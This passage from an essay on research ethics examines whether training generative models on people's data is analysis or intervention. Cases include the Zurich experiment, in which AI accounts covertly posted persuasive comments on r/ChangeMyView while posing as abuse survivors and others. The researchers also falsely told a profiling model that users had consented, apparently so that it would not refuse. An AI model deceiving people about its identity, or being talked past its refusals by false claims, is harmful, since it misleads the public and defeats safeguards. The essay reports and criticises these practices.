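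Nobody can check a prediction against what S would have wanted. Researchers can only test the method on people who can still speak, by asking them about hypothetical situations, and people may choose differently when the situation is real. People also disagree about what the model should predict. A patient with a morbid fear of needles might refuse an injection that would serve everything she cares about. Earp and colleagues agree with a critic, Schwan, that the model should follow her deeper values. This is sensible, but it makes the model harder to test, because a correct prediction of what she would have said could then count as a mistake.

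Other critics fear that relatives who disagree with the model will feel they have to disprove it. Earp and colleagues reply that relatives already have to justify themselves when they disagree with doctors, that use of the model should be optional, and that humans should remain responsible for the decision. A husband may still find it hard to disregard an answer that sounds like his wife.

As with forecasts from patients' charts, fine-tuning a model on S's emails is analysis, while a trial in which some families consulted the predictor and others did not would be an intervention. If a hospital adopted the predictor for ordinary care, the Common Rule would not apply, because the hospital would not be doing research, even though the consequences for S could be the same as in a trial.

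### Copying a face or voice without consent

Copying someone's appearance or voice takes far less material than predicting their choices. A model trained on millions of photographs has already learned how faces differ and how light falls on them, so it only has to learn what distinguishes the new face. In 2022, Google researchers showed that three to five photographs could be enough to fine-tune an image model on a particular subject. In 2023, Microsoft researchers presented a system that imitated a voice from a three-second recording, without further training.

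In mid-2025, somebody used an AI-generated imitation of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice to contact officials on Signal. According to a State Department cable, the impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them. Rubio's public speeches would have supplied enough recordings to imitate his voice.

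The main recent US federal law on such copies, the Take It Down Act, would not cover this case. It became law in May 2025 and penalises distributing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones (Kozlovski, *Deepfakes and Beyond*, 2025). It also requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 goes further and makes it an offence to create such an image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create it, even if nobody distributes it. For other copies, people in the US mostly have to rely on laws against fraud and impersonation and on state laws that protect a person's likeness or voice.

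In *Illusions of Control*, Binker Cosen (2026) argues that existing law struggles even with copies that companies offer consumers as a convenience. Such a copy can keep speaking for someone without their involvement, while the platform hosting it gains more and more control.

Research rules may offer little protection here either. A team could copy a podcaster's voice from public episodes and publish the model without involving a human subject as the Common Rule defines one. Yet the podcaster might object far more to this than to a researcher counting their medical chart in a table.

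### Danaher and Nyholm's conditions

In 2024, the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm proposed a "minimally viable permissibility principle" for digital duplicates. It says that making and using a copy of someone is permissible if five conditions hold:

- The person gives informed consent to the making of the copy and to its continuing use, and can withdraw it.
- The copy has at least some positive value.
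- People who deal with the copy know that it is one.
- Those responsible take appropriate steps to reduce the risks.
- The situation does not call for the real person.

A father who sends a copy of himself to his daughter's wedding would fail the last condition, even if the copy gave a good speech. Danaher and Nyholm offer the conditions as sufficient, not necessary, so a copy that fails one may still be permissible for some other reason. Meeting all the conditions makes a copy permissible, but not necessarily a good idea.

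Park's study plausibly meets the conditions. A predictor for S would not meet the first condition if she had never agreed to it, though its defenders could argue that an exception is justified because someone has to decide for her. The imitation of Rubio's voice fails several of the conditions.

The fourth condition may be the hardest to meet, because people can copy a digital file and send it anywhere. Pondering AI's *Technical Morality with John Danaher* reports that Danaher has declined to make a duplicate of himself, and stresses how hard it is to reduce the risks once a copy is circulating. The same problem weakens the first condition, since withdrawing consent achieves little if strangers already have the copy. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract* accepts the ethical conditions but argues that they need enforceable legal rights and suitable data systems to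 support them.

In *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people*, Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues (2026), including Nyholm, take a more flexible approach. They treat duplicates as tools for particular contexts and judge them by their harms and by whether their use is proportionate. Permission, transparency, authenticity and appropriate access all count, but their weight can differ between, for example, medicine and entertainment. This approach suits the variety of cases better than a single list, but it also gives developers more room to argue that consent matters less in their own field.

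### Making the copy and using it

Most of the harms people fear come from using a copy, such as when an impostor deceives an official or a hospital stops treatment because of a bad prediction. Young (2026), in *“Hollow Pursuits” and the Right Not to Be Simulated*, argues that making a copy can also be wrong. Young's test case is someone who builds an interactive copy of another person, talks to it once in private and deletes it at once. The person never finds out and suffers no obvious harm. Young writes that "permission to know is not permission to instantiate", and thinks the maker has still infringed, perhaps only weakly, the person's authority over their own identity.

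The obvious objection is that people imagine conversations with others all the time and need no permission. The philosopher Carl Öhman raised a version of this problem when he asked why making deepfake pornography for oneself should be wrong if private sexual fantasies are not. Young replies that a simulation exists outside its maker's mind and responds to what the maker does. That is a real difference, but it doesn't explain why the simulation should matter to someone who never learns of it.

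A better reason is the risk of misuse, which can justify restricting the making of a simulation before any misuse occurs. A fantasy cannot leak, but the maker of a simulation may keep it, share it or lose control of it, and the person it depicts cannot check that it is gone. This justification is strong for sexual images, which do great harm if they spread, and much weaker for a simulation that only predicts which films a friend will like.

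Consent has to cover how a person's copy may be used as well as its creation. One of Park's participants could reasonably object if an insurer questioned her simulated self about her health, even though she had willingly given the interview. Somebody also has to control access to the copy for as long as it exists.

### Copies of the dead

The Common Rule covers only living individuals, so someone who has died is not a human subject when a research team builds a model of them, however intimate the letters, recordings or medical notes it uses. This limit makes sense for procedures such as drawing blood, which cannot injure the dead, but less sense for a model, which can misrepresent a dead person or reveal what they kept secret. The GDPR also excludes the dead, while HIPAA protects their medical records for 50 years after death.

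A study that trains a model on a dead man's letters may still have living subjects. If the team gives his widow a chatbot that talks like him and records how she responds, she is a subject through interaction. The letters may also contain identifiable private information about his living relatives and friends.

Some commercial services avoid the problem of consent by involving people before they die. *The Many Faces of Indeterminacy in Interactive Deadbots* describes HereAfter AI, whose customers record stories that an avatar later retrieves for their families, and StoryFile, which does something similar with video. A generative copy can say things that the dead person never said, so consent to recording stories would not obviously cover it. According to *Ethical dilemmas and the reconstruction of subjectivity in digital mourning*, most platforms give people no way to record, before they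 die, whether they agree to such use of their data. *The Specter of Corporate Necromancy* warns that companies could come to control and exploit copies of the dead.

Danaher and Nyholm think that anyone who makes a copy of a person should normally get that person's consent before they die. Where that is impossible, they suggest banning copies for a period after death, perhaps like the 70 years that copyright commonly lasts. They allow that there may be exceptions, such as copying a politician for research.

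People also make copies of relatives who are alive but can no longer speak for themselves, for example because of dementia. *Non-death loss and GenAI* proposes restricting such copies if the person did not consent beforehand and nobody has valid authority to decide for them. In research, the Common Rule can protect a woman with dementia while a team builds a copy of her from her private letters, but that protection ends when she dies, even if the team keeps using the copy.

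## The Zurich experiment: a model trained on a forum and then posted to it

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit debating forum with almost four million users. Some of the comments came from a model the team had trained on the forum's past discussions. The accounts posed as invented people, not as copies of real ones. The case helps show where analysis ends and intervention begins, because the same team trained a model on a community's words and then used it to change minds in that community.

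### How the experiment worked

People on r/ChangeMyView post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta" (∆). In *Can AI Change Your View?*, a summary that they circulated without their names, the researchers explain that they randomly assigned each new post to one of three conditions:

- **Generic:** ready-made language models received only the post.
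- **Personalization:** the same models also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. Another model had inferred these from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
- **Community-aligned:** the team used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that it had fine-tuned on comments that earned deltas before the experiment.

For every post, the system wrote 16 draft replies, and a model chose the best one in a knockout tournament. One of the team's accounts then posted the winner after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes. The researchers say one of them checked every comment for harmful or unethical content.

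These checks let through many false identities. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one account that posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, another that wrote "as a Black man", and a third that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used a language model to label 1,532 of the comments, which the forum's moderators had released with Reddit's permission. In 43% of them, the account claimed a social or professional identity or a personal experience to support its argument.

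### What the comments achieved

The researchers measured how often their accounts' comments earned a delta and compared that rate with the rate for people who replied directly to posts on the forum.

| Condition | Share of comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalization | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Community-aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human commenters | 2.7% | 2–3% |

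The AI comments did three to six times as well as the human ones, but profiling the posters made little visible difference. If the three conditions were about equal in size, the personalized and generic comments differed by roughly two deltas. The model trained on the forum's own comments did worst of the three, so the AI comments' persuasiveness did not come from training on the community's data.

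The figures also have weaknesses. The team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because it left out posts that had since disappeared from the forum. If unconvinced posters deleted their posts more often, this inflated the rates. It probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the AI and humans, since the overall rate would still have been about 6.6% if none of the missing posts had produced a delta. The comparison with humans is also rough. Every post in the experiment got an AI comment, so there was no untreated group, and the human figure includes people who quickly wrote a sentence, while the AI posted the best of 16 drafts. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* adds that the study did not control for bots and trolls on the forum. A delta also records only what a poster says in public at the time, so it doesn't show whether the new view lasts.

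The Decoder gives larger totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas. It isn't clear why the counts differ. Reddit had hidden many of the team's accounts from other users, and the team may not have counted comments that nobody could see.

A later paper, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), reports that across 18,978 conversations, AI systems reliably persuaded people better than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. The capability the Zurich team studied is therefore real, whatever the faults of its measurements.

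### Classifying each step

The Common Rule does not normally apply to a Swiss university, but its definitions help to separate the steps.

Fine-tuning GPT-4o on old comments would usually count as analysis of public data, which the Common Rule either does not cover or exempts. Researchers who use such data seldom seek ethics review. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 survey of studies using Reddit data, only 13.9% of which mentioned an ethics board or anything similar.

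The forum's moderators made much the same distinction. OpenAI had also tested its models' persuasiveness on r/ChangeMyView discussions, but it used a downloaded copy and posted nothing, which the moderators cited as a better way to do such research. One of them told Retraction Watch (in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*) that the Zurich team was "actively manipulating members of the subreddit rather than simply observing data".

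Inferring posters' attributes is harder to classify. The team used only public posts and contacted nobody to do it. But a guess at someone's ethnicity or politics can be new information the person chose not to give. That would make the poster a human subject if the team could readily identify them. Most people on Reddit use pseudonyms, but 100 posts and a location would sometimes have been enough to identify someone.

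The researchers told the profiling model that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", which was false. They apparently expected it to refuse the task otherwise. In *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations*, Coleman quotes Matt Hodgkinson of the Directory of Open Access Journals, who found it ironic that the researchers "needed to lie to the LLM".

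Writing the 16 drafts affected no one on the forum, and the team posted only one of them. Posting that draft was both an interaction and an intervention, because the team communicated with a living person, changed what that person saw, and recorded the response for research. The US exemption for benign behavioural interventions would not have applied, because nobody had agreed to take part.

Jaidka and Ahmed classed their study of the released comments as exempt from ethics review because it analysed public, machine-written text. That is reasonable, and it means that the Zurich team's posting of the comments was an intervention, while studying the same text a year later was analysis.

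### Training a model in order to use it on the same people

The team fine-tuned its model in order to post the model's output to the forum, so the training was arguably already part of the intervention. A US university could not have exempted the study based on the training alone. Its board would have reviewed both steps together, much as a board reviewing a drug trial also checks what the drug contains.

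However, making the pill does nothing to the patients, and fine-tuning did nothing to the people on r/ChangeMyView, whose discussions would have gone on as before if the team had stopped there. The training used comments by people who had persuaded others, whereas the experiment tried to persuade people who had posted an opinion. In the generic condition, the team intervened just as much without training a model on the forum.

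Someone who had earned a delta through patient argument could still resent that the team used their comment to help deceive other members. The family doctors' objection to Foresight was also about the purpose of the training. A board can take this kind of objection seriously without calling the training an intervention. The intended use gives the board a reason to review the project before training starts, while the team can still ask the forum's moderators and change its plans.

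### Advice that the researchers could ignore

The Ethics Committee of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed the project beforehand, in April 2024, as one of four studies on using AI to reduce political polarization. According to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), the committee called it "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers told nobody on the forum until they had finished collecting data, and they broke its rule against undisclosed AI comments.

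The committee could not stop the researchers. A university spokesperson said in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* that the committee's assessments are recommendations without legal force, and that the researchers are responsible for carrying out and publishing their work. The researchers nevertheless wrote in their summary that the committee approved the study. In the US, a federally funded team would have needed a review board's approval before starting a non-exempt study like this.

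The committee may also have reviewed a different experiment from the one that took place. In a statement quoted by Search Engine Journal, the moderators said the committee had authorised "values based arguments" and that the researchers switched to "personalized and fine-tuned arguments" without consulting it again. If so, the committee had considered neither the profiling nor the training. The choice of model determined what people on the forum read, though a team might regard a new model as a technical detail.

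### The complaint and what followed

The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, and the moderators told the forum about the experiment on 26 April. The moderators also complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. The faculty's ethics commission replied that it had formally warned the lead researcher but that it did not have the authority to block publication. It added that suppressing the results would be disproportionate, because the project had produced important insights and the risks, such as trauma, were "minimal".

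Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The company banned the accounts and said it was making formal legal demands of the university and the researchers. The researchers then decided not to publish.

The researchers later apologized in full and permanently stopped using the data from the experiment, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. This did not obviously cover the fine-tuned model, which the team had trained on older comments. The university said that its committee would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments. Reddit improved its tools for detecting fake accounts and, according to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025), increased its efforts to verify that users are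 human.

### The researchers' defence

The researchers maintained that the experiment would not have worked if people had known about it. In a reply quoted in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025), they said that earlier studies had often used paid participants in artificial settings, and that such studies can't show how people respond to covert persuasion, which is how a propagandist would use AI. They also argued that people come to this forum to hear arguments against their own views. Reddit had hidden 21 of their 34 accounts within two weeks, and the remaining 13 posted about 10 to 15 comments a day, compared with about 7,000 forum-wide.

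The forum's members had asked for counterarguments from other people, under rules that forbade undisclosed AI. When an account falsely claims to have survived abuse, it gives readers false evidence as well as an argument. The moderators said they would have refused permission, but that does not make it impractical to ask.

The Oxford bioethicist Angeliki Kerasidou told Ho that deception is sometimes justified in research with high social value, but also stressed the need to engage with the communities being studied. The Zurich commission judged the risks minimal, and a US board that agreed might have waived consent. But a waiver must not harm people's rights, and the invented abuse survivors would have been hard to reconcile with that condition. Reviewers with the power to refuse would have had to consider these comments before anyone read them, though they might still have approved them.

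The commission's assessment also concentrated on harm to individuals. Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, was concerned about the forum itself. If members can no longer trust that they are arguing with people, the forum may stop working, even for those who never saw one of the team's comments. Getting consent from each poster would not have addressed this, since the other members would not have been asked.

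A later experiment studied hidden persuasion without involving strangers on a public forum, which suggests that researchers can learn about it with less deception. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 participants to different chatbots, one of which quietly argued against the participant's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this chatbot had shifted attitudes by the equivalent of about one percentage point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 21. Participants knew they were talking to a chatbot, so the experiment can't show what happens when people mistake an AI for a human.

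### The Facebook emotional contagion study

In Zurich, one university was responsible for both the training and the posting, whereas in Facebook's experiment on the emotional tone of news feeds, a company carried out the intervention and university researchers helped write it up. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) report that for one week in 2012, Facebook gave each positive post a 10% to 90% chance of being left out of a given viewing of a user's news feed, and did the same with negative posts for other users. People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words, about one fewer per thousand words they wrote.

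Kramer worked for Facebook, and Guillory was a doctoral student at Cornell, where Hancock taught. The journal's editor thought that Cornell's ethics board had approved their part because the data already existed. But according to Cornell's statement, reprinted in The Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014), the board saw no need for a review because Hancock had seen only results, never users' data, and so was not directly engaged in research on people.

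Yet the paper credits all three authors with designing the research, and Cornell acknowledged that its researchers took part in "initial discussions". Their part may have been small, but if they helped decide what Facebook would do to people's feeds, it is misleading to describe them only as analysts of existing results.

The federal test made this outcome possible. According to HHS's *When is an institution considered to be "engaged in research"?*, an institution is generally engaged when its employees or agents obtain data through intervention or interaction, obtain identifiable private information for research, or obtain people's consent. The list does not include designing an experiment that others carry out. The Common Rule also did not bind Facebook, and Social Science Space's *On the ethics of Facebook and drawing the right conclusions* (2014) concluded that nobody seemed to have broken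 US law. The journal published the paper, then issued an expression of concern that Facebook's methods might not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and allowing people to opt out.

By Cornell's account, Facebook had already run the experiment when the board considered it. The board could still have asked whether the university should be associated with the work, but it was too late to protect the people whose feeds Facebook had changed.

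### When one body trains a model and another uses it

Grimmelmann (2015), in *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, describes the danger of "IRB laundering", in which a regulated institution outsources enough of a study to an unregulated one to avoid ethics review and informed consent. Institutions can also skip these safeguards unintentionally if each looks only at its own part of the study.

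Generative models make it easy to divide the work, since one group can train a model and another can use it years later without the two ever meeting. The table shows what a US ethics board would probably review if a project like Zurich's were split between organisations.

| Who trains the model on the forum | Who posts its comments | What a board would probably review |
|---|---|---|
| A university with federal funding | The same university | The whole project |
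| A company | The university | The posting, perhaps with little information about the training |
| The university | A company using its own money | Neither |
| A company using its own money | The same company | Neither |

The Zurich experiment combined the first two arrangements. OpenAI and other companies had trained the underlying models, and the university's team fine-tuned one of them and posted the comments. A committee could therefore consider the part that affected people, though it had no power to stop that part.

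The third arrangement is more troubling. Suppose a university team fine-tunes a model on comments that earned deltas and publishes it. A political consulting firm then uses the model to post on the forum under false identities for four months and sends the university a table of results without usernames, which the team uses to write a paper. A review board would probably treat the training as analysis of public data and the paper, as at Cornell, as work with someone else's results. Since the firm has no board, people on the forum would have gone through much the same experiment as in Zurich without anyone having reviewed any part of it.

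A board could prevent some of this by asking about the whole project. After the Facebook study, a commentator in Relias Media's *Special Report* suggested that institutions ask more about how others collected the data they are offered. For a model, a board would also have to ask who will use it and on whom. If the university's team helped the firm plan the posting, the two parts belong in one review, even if only the firm's employees do the posting.

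If the team that trains a model doesn't plan to post its comments, how well it can foresee their use by others depends on the model. OpenAI could hardly have predicted that researchers would use GPT-4o to impersonate an abuse survivor on r/ChangeMyView. A team that trains a model on one forum's most persuasive comments can easily guess where somebody might use it. That is a good reason to expect more from such a team, such as restricting who gets a copy. The organisation that posts the comments is still responsible for doing so, since only it decides whom to approach and what to conceal.

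Conditions of use are a weaker safeguard. Jaidka and Ahmed note that OpenAI's policies require users to tell people when they are dealing with an automated system. The Zurich team used OpenAI's models for months without doing so. OpenAI could at least have cut off the team's access, but a developer that has released a model's parameters has no comparable way to stop someone running a downloaded copy.

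## Four answers to the question and the objections to each

Under the Common Rule's definitions, the Zurich team analysed the forum's old comments when it trained a model on them, and intervened when it posted new comments. But those definitions are much older than generative models and may leave out what people object to. One can accept them and classify training as analysis, broaden them so that training counts as an intervention, add a third category for training, or conclude that the distinction is a poor guide to how much protection people need.

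### Training is analysis

Researchers who reuse stored data often take this view for granted. Spelled out, the argument is:

- Researchers intervene on people by doing something to them or their surroundings, and interact with them by communicating.
- Training a model on stored data does neither.
- If the model later harms someone, the harm comes from a further act, such as publishing the model or prompting it for a patient's diagnosis, and others can judge that act separately.
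- Training is therefore analysis, and it needs no more review than other analyses of the same data.

Researchers routinely reason this way about data in general, as two recent papers show. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026), a study of app store reviews, states that it did not need an ethics board's approval because its data are "public, non-interventional, and de-identified". *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) gives a similar reason for its work on psychotherapy transcripts, which came without identifiers or a key linking them to patients. It then assures readers that the AI service used to score the transcripts does not train its models on them. This would be an odd ethical assurance if training were just another analysis. But the researchers held the transcripts under a licence and may have been thinking only of its terms.

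Metcalf and Crawford explain where this view comes from, though they think it protects people poorly. Statisticians and computer scientists have traditionally seen their work as being about systems and mathematics, and have treated data about people as material for testing those systems. Some internet scholars have also argued that online research is the study of cultural texts, which would make it more like history or biography than an experiment. On that view, training a model on a forum's posts is an elaborate way of reading them.

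The argument rightly holds people responsible for their own choices. A hospital can keep a model on a locked system or put it online, and the training run is the same either way. If the online model exposes a patient's information, whoever decided to put it online deserves most of the blame.

Critics object that training creates a capacity for harm that may be impossible to reverse. *LLM research on public biosignals data is needed to protect patients* lists "the practical irreversibility of model training" among the risks people should be told about before researchers release their health data. But a developer who can't remove one person's influence without retraining can still delete the whole model, as long as nobody else has a copy. Releasing the model is therefore the main irreversible step, and a hospital that trains a model, tests it and deletes it has done little that it can't undo.

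That reply doesn't fully meet the objection. Judging later acts separately protects people only if somebody can judge those acts before they happen, and a person who downloads a model asks nobody's permission. Suppose a locksmith copies a house key from a photograph. Cutting the key is not burglary, even if somebody else later uses it to break in. We might still want locksmiths to ask questions before they cut the key, because nobody will be there to ask later. In the same way, the objection is a good reason to review some training more closely than other analyses, but not a reason to stop calling it analysis.

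### Training is an intervention

The case for this answer is a reconstruction. Metcalf and Crawford come close to it when they argue that the regulations' idea of intervention fits data science badly. But they think the nearest thing to an intervention in data analytics is collecting the data, not analysing it. A defender could start from the part of the US definition that covers people's surroundings:

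- Changing someone's environment for research purposes is an intervention, even if nobody touches or contacts them.
- A model that can repeat a person's words or imitate them is a new object in their environment, which others can consult without asking them.
- Training creates that object.
- Training a model on someone's data is therefore an intervention on them.

This is most plausible for simulated people. A podcaster whose voice anyone can now imitate may have to warn relatives about fake calls and agree on a password with the bank, so the podcaster's life has changed even though no researcher contacted them.

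Even so, the case doesn't fit the Common Rule well. Under the rule, an intervention makes someone a human subject only if the investigator obtains information through it. A researcher who changes the noise in a room does so to see how the people in it respond. A team that trains a voice model learns from recordings it already has, not from the podcaster's response to being copied. If the team put the model online to see whether the podcaster lost listeners, it would be experimenting on the podcaster, but the manipulation would be putting the model online, not training it.

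The argument also covers far too much. A biographer who works only from letters and newspapers creates an object through which strangers come to know someone. The book quotes its subject, may damage their reputation, and will probably outlast them. If adding such an object to a person's environment is an intervention, then so is publishing a biography, or a league table of surgeons. (The Common Rule excludes biography from its definition of research. But it does so even when the biographer interviews the subject, so the exclusion doesn't settle whether writing the book is an intervention.)

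A defender might answer that a biography describes one person while a model may draw on data from millions. But scale usually makes the effect on each person smaller, even if it makes the total harm larger. If scale were what mattered, Foresight, which was trained on data from 57 million patients, would be a clearer case of intervention than a model fine-tuned on one woman's emails, even though only the email model could imitate anyone.

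Appealing to targeting avoids that result, because it counts the email model as an intervention and leaves out Foresight. But biographies and some analyses are also about particular people. Metcalf and Crawford describe a 2016 study that tried to confirm the identity of the street artist Banksy. The researchers took a man whom a newspaper had named, searched electoral rolls for his and his wife's old addresses, and worked out where he had probably gone to school and played football. They then compared these places with the locations of Banksy's works, using a statistical technique that police use to find serial killers. They said they had used only public data out of respect for his privacy. The study was closely targeted at one person, and he had good reason to object to it. But searching an electoral roll doesn't do anything to the people listed on it. Targeting is a reason for more care,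 whether or not the research is an intervention.

The defender could argue instead that purpose makes training an intervention, since the Zurich team trained its model to change minds on the forum. But the training alone affected nobody there, just as a threatening letter affects nobody if its author never sends it. On this view, two identical training runs could also differ in kind because their developers had different aims. Training a general-purpose model would then not be an intervention on anyone, even if a stranger later used the model exactly as the Zurich team used its own.

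A better way to distinguish a model from a biography is that users can get answers from a model of a person, in that person's style, to almost any question, including ones a biographer never considered. This difference is important, but it concerns what the developer has made and doesn't show that the developer has done anything to the person.

### Training makes something out of a person

The next answer treats the making itself as the important act. Biomedicine has a well-known precedent in cell lines, which are cells that keep dividing in a laboratory and that researchers can copy and share. Commentators have compared training data to the most famous of these lines, but the step from the comparison to a separate category is a reconstruction:

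- Some research neither acts on a person nor merely learns about them, but uses what came from them to make a lasting product.
- Growing a cell line from a patient's tissue is research of this kind.
- A generative model resembles a cell line, because it outlasts the study, others can copy it, and they can use it for purposes nobody planned.
- Training therefore belongs in a category of its own, with its own rules on consent and control.

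In 1951, doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital treated Henrietta Lacks, a 30-year-old Black woman, for an aggressive cervical cancer. As *Lessons from HeLa Cells* recounts, they took tissue during her diagnosis and treatment and passed some of it to a researcher without telling her, which was common practice. Scientists had long tried and failed to keep human cells growing outside the body. Lacks's cells, which they named HeLa, kept dividing and still do. She died soon afterwards. The original researchers gave the cells to anyone who asked. Other people eventually made a great deal of money from them, while her family stayed poor and had limited access to health care.

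*Data Hazards as An Ethical Toolkit for Neuroscience* reports that more than 110,000 scientific publications have used HeLa cells. It proposes warning labels for research projects and would label any work with these cells "Lacks Informed Consent". On this view, the lack of consent in 1951 still counts against a study that begins today.

In *Reclaiming informed consent to train mental health AI with patient data*, Larrauri, Martinez-Martin and Torous (2026) apply the lesson to companies that train AI on therapy transcripts and rely on terms of service for permission. They fear a repeat of what happened to Lacks, with patients' data in place of tissue. They want companies to ask for separate, explicit consent to training and patients to lead the governance of such data.

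The research on Lacks's cells involved no further contact with her. Her doctors touched her to treat her, and the researcher worked with what they passed on. If a laboratory did the same today with leftover tissue that had no name attached, the patient would not count as a human subject under the Common Rule. Many people still think Lacks was wronged, so the lack of contact in training doesn't show that training wrongs nobody.

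### The proposal to require consent for all biospecimens

US agencies tried to close this gap for tissue in September 2015, when HHS and 15 other departments and agencies proposed treating research on any biospecimen as human subjects research, even if nobody could tell whose it was. Investigators would have needed consent, which boards could only rarely have waived, though a patient could have given it once for all future studies. The agencies thought that most people wanted to be asked, and that using their tissue without consent put publicly funded research in an "increasingly untenable position", according to the Federal Register notice. These concerns mattered more to the agencies than the risk of leaks.

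The agencies also offered two narrower versions. One covered only whole genome sequencing, and the other covered any technique that produces information unique to one person, which the agencies called "bio-unique information". A presidential bioethics commission preferred the second because it focused on what a technology can reveal rather than on one kind of material. The second would also be the easiest to adapt to generative models, since a board could ask whether a training method produces something that points to one person.

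Almost half of the commenters on the draft rule addressed its main proposal, and 80% of those opposed it, many of them patients. People with desmoid tumours, which are rare and can lead to the loss of a limb, feared that researchers would run out of tissue to study. Hospitals objected to the cost of recording and tracking consent. Some commenters predicted that small and rural hospitals would stop collecting samples, leaving researchers with samples from an unrepresentative set of patients.

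An employee of California's health department reported that when the state sought consent for research on newborns' dried blood spots, staff managed to ask only 52% of new parents, and 90% of those agreed. Out of every 100 families, about 47 agreed, 5 refused, and nobody asked the other 48, so the difficulty of asking accounted for nearly all the missing consents.

Supporters mostly wanted researchers to consult them every time, and many disliked the idea of one general consent. One supporter compared using someone's tissue without permission to taking their land, house or arm.

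The agencies dropped the proposal in the 2017 final rule, saying that the comments cast doubt on their belief about what the public wanted. This was a weak test of public opinion, because people who write to regulators are not a random sample. The agencies still accepted that people have an interest in deciding such things, and said that any future proposal should weigh this interest against measured costs to research. They also required some consent forms to state that researchers may remove identifiers and reuse the material, and to say whether the person will share in any commercial profit, but this helps only people who get a consent form.

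A rule requiring consent for training would face similar objections. If half of all patients were never asked, a medical model would have little data on the kinds of people left out, and its forecasts for them would be less accurate. Tracking consent may be a smaller obstacle, since England's health service already records a national opt-out for millions of electronic records. In 2015, SACHRP suggested a compromise for biospecimens that would also suit models. It recommended public education, a right to opt out, stricter standards against what it called "dignity harms", and legal penalties for anyone who re-identifies people.

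### Where the cell-line comparison fails

HeLa cells came entirely from Henrietta Lacks, so her relatives can base a claim to control or profit on the fact that the cells would not exist without her. Foresight would be almost exactly the same without any one of its 57 million patients, so a patient making a similar claim could point only to a contribution too small to measure. The comparison therefore suits a model fine-tuned on one person much better than a model of a whole population.

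Every HeLa cell also carries genetic information that is specific to Lacks and similar to that of her relatives, as *Who Can Use Your Cells or Tissues for Scientific Research?* points out. A model, by contrast, may hold none of a given person's data. And tissue was once part of the patient's body, whereas a chart is a record that doctors wrote about the patient, so the doctors and the hospital have some claim to it as well. (A therapy transcript is closer to tissue in this respect, because much of it is in the patient's own words.)

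The comparison understates the problem in one way. A generative model trained on a person's data can produce a message that the person's children might believe their parent wrote. Researchers learned facts about Lacks's genes from her cells, but the cells could not produce such a message.

The new category would also need a boundary. A formula that predicts heart attacks is a lasting product made from patients' records, and so is a table of safe drug doses. If all such products count, the category includes most of what medical researchers now call analysis. If only products that can reproduce or imitate someone count, a board often can't classify a project in advance, because nobody knows what a model has memorized until they test it. Models designed to imitate one person are an exception, because their developers know from the start what they are making. A separate category would be workable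 for those models, and it would give boards a reason to require consent before training.

### The line is the wrong test

The remaining answer gives up on classifying training and asks what the classification is for:

- Boards distinguish intervention from analysis in order to decide how much protection people need.
- Some interventions hardly affect anyone, such as having adults play a harmless online game, while some analyses can expose a person's psychiatric history.
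- The distinction is therefore a poor guide to how much protection people need.
- Boards should instead ask directly about whatever makes research on people objectionable.

One practical advantage of the distinction is that a researcher can apply it in minutes. Any replacement requires more judgement, and boards already disagree about whether crowdworkers are human subjects. Supporters of this answer also disagree about what boards should ask instead.

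One proposal is that a board should assess risk by considering how likely a model is to expose or hurt someone, how badly, and who will be able to use it. Tonekaboni and colleagues built their tests of health-record models on this idea, since revealing that a patient has HIV is far more serious than revealing a normal blood count. An advantage of this approach is that experiments can answer many of the questions it raises.

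But a low risk doesn't answer every objection. Some opponents of the biospecimen proposal cited a study that put the risk of re-identification after a break-in at 0.22%. That figure is relevant to people who fear exposure, but not to those who simply wanted to be asked. The family doctors who objected to Foresight also didn't rely on evidence that it had leaked anything.

Boards may also be the wrong bodies to assess some risks. Many harms from AI fall on groups, and most boards believe they are not allowed to consider such harms. SACHRP therefore suggested that HHS weigh the benefits and harms to groups when it decides which AI projects to fund. A funder can do this before a project starts, but it has no say over companies that pay for their own research.

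### Contextual integrity

Another approach is to ask whether researchers are using information in the way people had reason to expect when they gave it. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) argued that each part of social life has its own norms about who may learn what. It may be improper, for example, for an employer to have information that a patient properly gives a doctor. Nissenbaum held that breaking these norms violates privacy, even if the information was visible to the public, and that such violations are a form of injustice.

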